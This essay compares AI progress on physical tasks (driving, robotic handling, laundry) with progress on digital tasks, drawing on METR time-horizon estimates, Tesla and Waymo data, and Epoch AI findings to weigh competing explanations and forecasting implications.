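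METR estimated the horizon for driving differently, using Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars drove between disengagements, when the driver had to take over. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements come at random, every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance is 50% when t = k × ln 2, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of 69 minutes.

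Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and coding were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's cars was doubling about every 20 months. If both trends lasted five years, a horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold, while Tesla's would grow eightfold.

This is evidence that one physical skill improved more slowly, but driving is the only physical domain for which METR reports a growth rate. The data come from one company's customers, who may use the software mainly where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of that company. METR also included RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but did not test how closely the difficulty of those tasks follows their length. Some of the human times are also rough, such as those for the mathematics problems, which come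 from a METR researcher timing himself.

The software trend has weaknesses too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it acknowledged that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours (METR, 2026). These problems could change the estimated doubling time by some months, but they seem unlikely to raise it from four months to 20.

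Newer results have widened the gap. The best software horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported 27 hours on its newer tasks, which at face value would mean almost five doublings in 20 months. Tesla's horizon would have doubled once over the same period on the 2025 trend.

Computer use, another digital skill, caught up in that time. METR had found that horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding, and did not know whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. One of the benchmarks, OSWorld, consists of simple computer tasks that take a person about two minutes, according to Epoch AI. The best score nearly tripled during 2025, to just above the 72.4% people had scored. Clicking on the right part of a screen requires perception and a kind of aim, which had seemed to be weak points for machines.

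A 50% horizon is also much less useful in driving than in programming. An AI that fails at half of its coding tasks can still save time if someone checks its work. American drivers have about one reported crash per 530,000 miles, which at 30 miles per hour would be a 50% horizon of about 12,000 hours. A car would need about 13 doublings to get there from 100 minutes. That would take more than 21 years at 20 months per doubling, and a little over four years at four months per doubling. Most disengagements are much less serious than crashes, so the true gap is smaller. But AI can be late to physical tasks like driving both because progress is slower and because the standard is much higher.

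### Which explanation fits the cases?

The shortage of robot data explains fairly well why machines learned to write before they learned to handle objects skilfully. Epoch AI notes that in 2013 Frey and Osborne expected computerisation to depend on programmers planning for every contingency, an assumption that generative AI overturned. Machines could instead learn from examples, which were scarce for robots. But a shortage of data doesn't explain Tesla's delay. Its customers have driven billions of miles with its software, far more than Waymo's cars have driven by themselves, yet Waymo still has the larger driverless service.

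The harm a rare error can do explains driving better than the physical-digital distinction does. It also fits radiology and Watson, two digital cases that the distinction doesn't explain, and it helps explain the running records, since a robot can fall at the finish and still win. It doesn't explain laundry machines, which were among the worst disappointments even though a badly folded shirt hurts nobody.

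Another explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. Narayanan argues that AI can't practise legal reasoning as it practises chess, because nothing gives immediate and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. This explanation fits mathematics, code and robot running, which can be timed. It doesn't fit essays and conversation, whose quality is hard to check automatically, because AI learned to produce good ones sooner than many people expected. It also doesn't fit LEGO, because a computer can easily check whether a model matches its instructions, but no robot can build whatever set it is given.

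Rules and liability matter most once a machine works. They help explain why a doctor still reads every scan and why driverless taxis couldn't charge for rides in San Francisco before 2022. They don't explain why the chatbots of 2016 and the folding machines fell short of forecasts, since neither needed a special licence.

The gap between capability and deployment explains the errors about jobs, both physical and digital. In his August 2026 post on four time scales, Brooks argues that the gap should be wider for physical products because copying a program costs almost nothing if the computers already exist, while each robot or car needs parts, a factory and maintenance. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, 33 years before Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. But the gap can't explain errors about capability, such as those about laundry and the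 Putnam contest. It also doesn't fit the 2025 revenue of AI companies, which was nearly twice the median forecast.

No single explanation covers every case, and physical tasks vary too much to be treated as one category. Of the 14 robot tasks that Epoch AI rated in February 2026, all three navigation tasks had reached pilot or full commercial use, but among the 11 that involved handling objects, only warehouse picking had. A 10-centimetre error that is harmless when a robot crosses a room would be a problem when it reaches for a glass. Robots also handle objects better when the objects are alike. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, while Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans.

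A forecaster would therefore do better to ask how much precision a task needs, how varied its objects are and how much harm a mistake can do. Running on a marked course is easy by all three measures. Driving requires extreme reliability, and housework requires precision with endlessly varied objects. Asking these questions would also have given forecasters a warning about Watson that dividing tasks into physical and digital would not.

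### Will physical tasks keep lagging?

Digital progress is already helping robots. Epoch AI found that every leading company working on the hardest household and factory tasks now adapts a model pretrained on broad data. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks. Better language models should also help robots plan chores and keep track of them, and AI that writes code can speed up robotics research. If handling objects is mainly a software problem, it could improve as abruptly as image recognition did.

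But better software doesn't remove the limits of a robot's battery. Epoch AI reports that the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours, and that wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. Developers also have to test machines in real time. To show with 95% confidence that its robot fails at fewer than one chore in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each takes half an hour, 100 robots working 20 hours a day can finish in less than a day. Showing that the robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours would take the same fleet about four years without a serious injury. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in 15 days, but the company would first have to put that many robots near people, the same difficulty that driverless car developers faced.

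Manufacturing adds delay. Waymo's fleet roughly doubled in the 13 months to September 2026, to about 3,800 cars. Even if it kept doubling at that rate, it would take about ten years to reach 1% of the roughly 290 million vehicles in the US, though a busy taxi does the work of several private cars.

The lag in capability could therefore shrink well before the lag in deployment. Forecasters who have learned to push back every date for physical tasks may now be too pessimistic, as the State of AI Report was when it predicted that investment in humanoids would fade.

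How much digital progress speeds up a project depends on how much of the project's time goes to digital work. A robot might need three years of research and programming, then two years of building, testing and fitting out a factory. If AI made the first stage ten times faster and left the second unchanged, the project would take 2.3 years instead of five. A forecaster who ignored the help from AI would predict a date almost three years too late, while one who assumed that the whole project would go ten times faster would expect the robot in six months, nearly two years too early.
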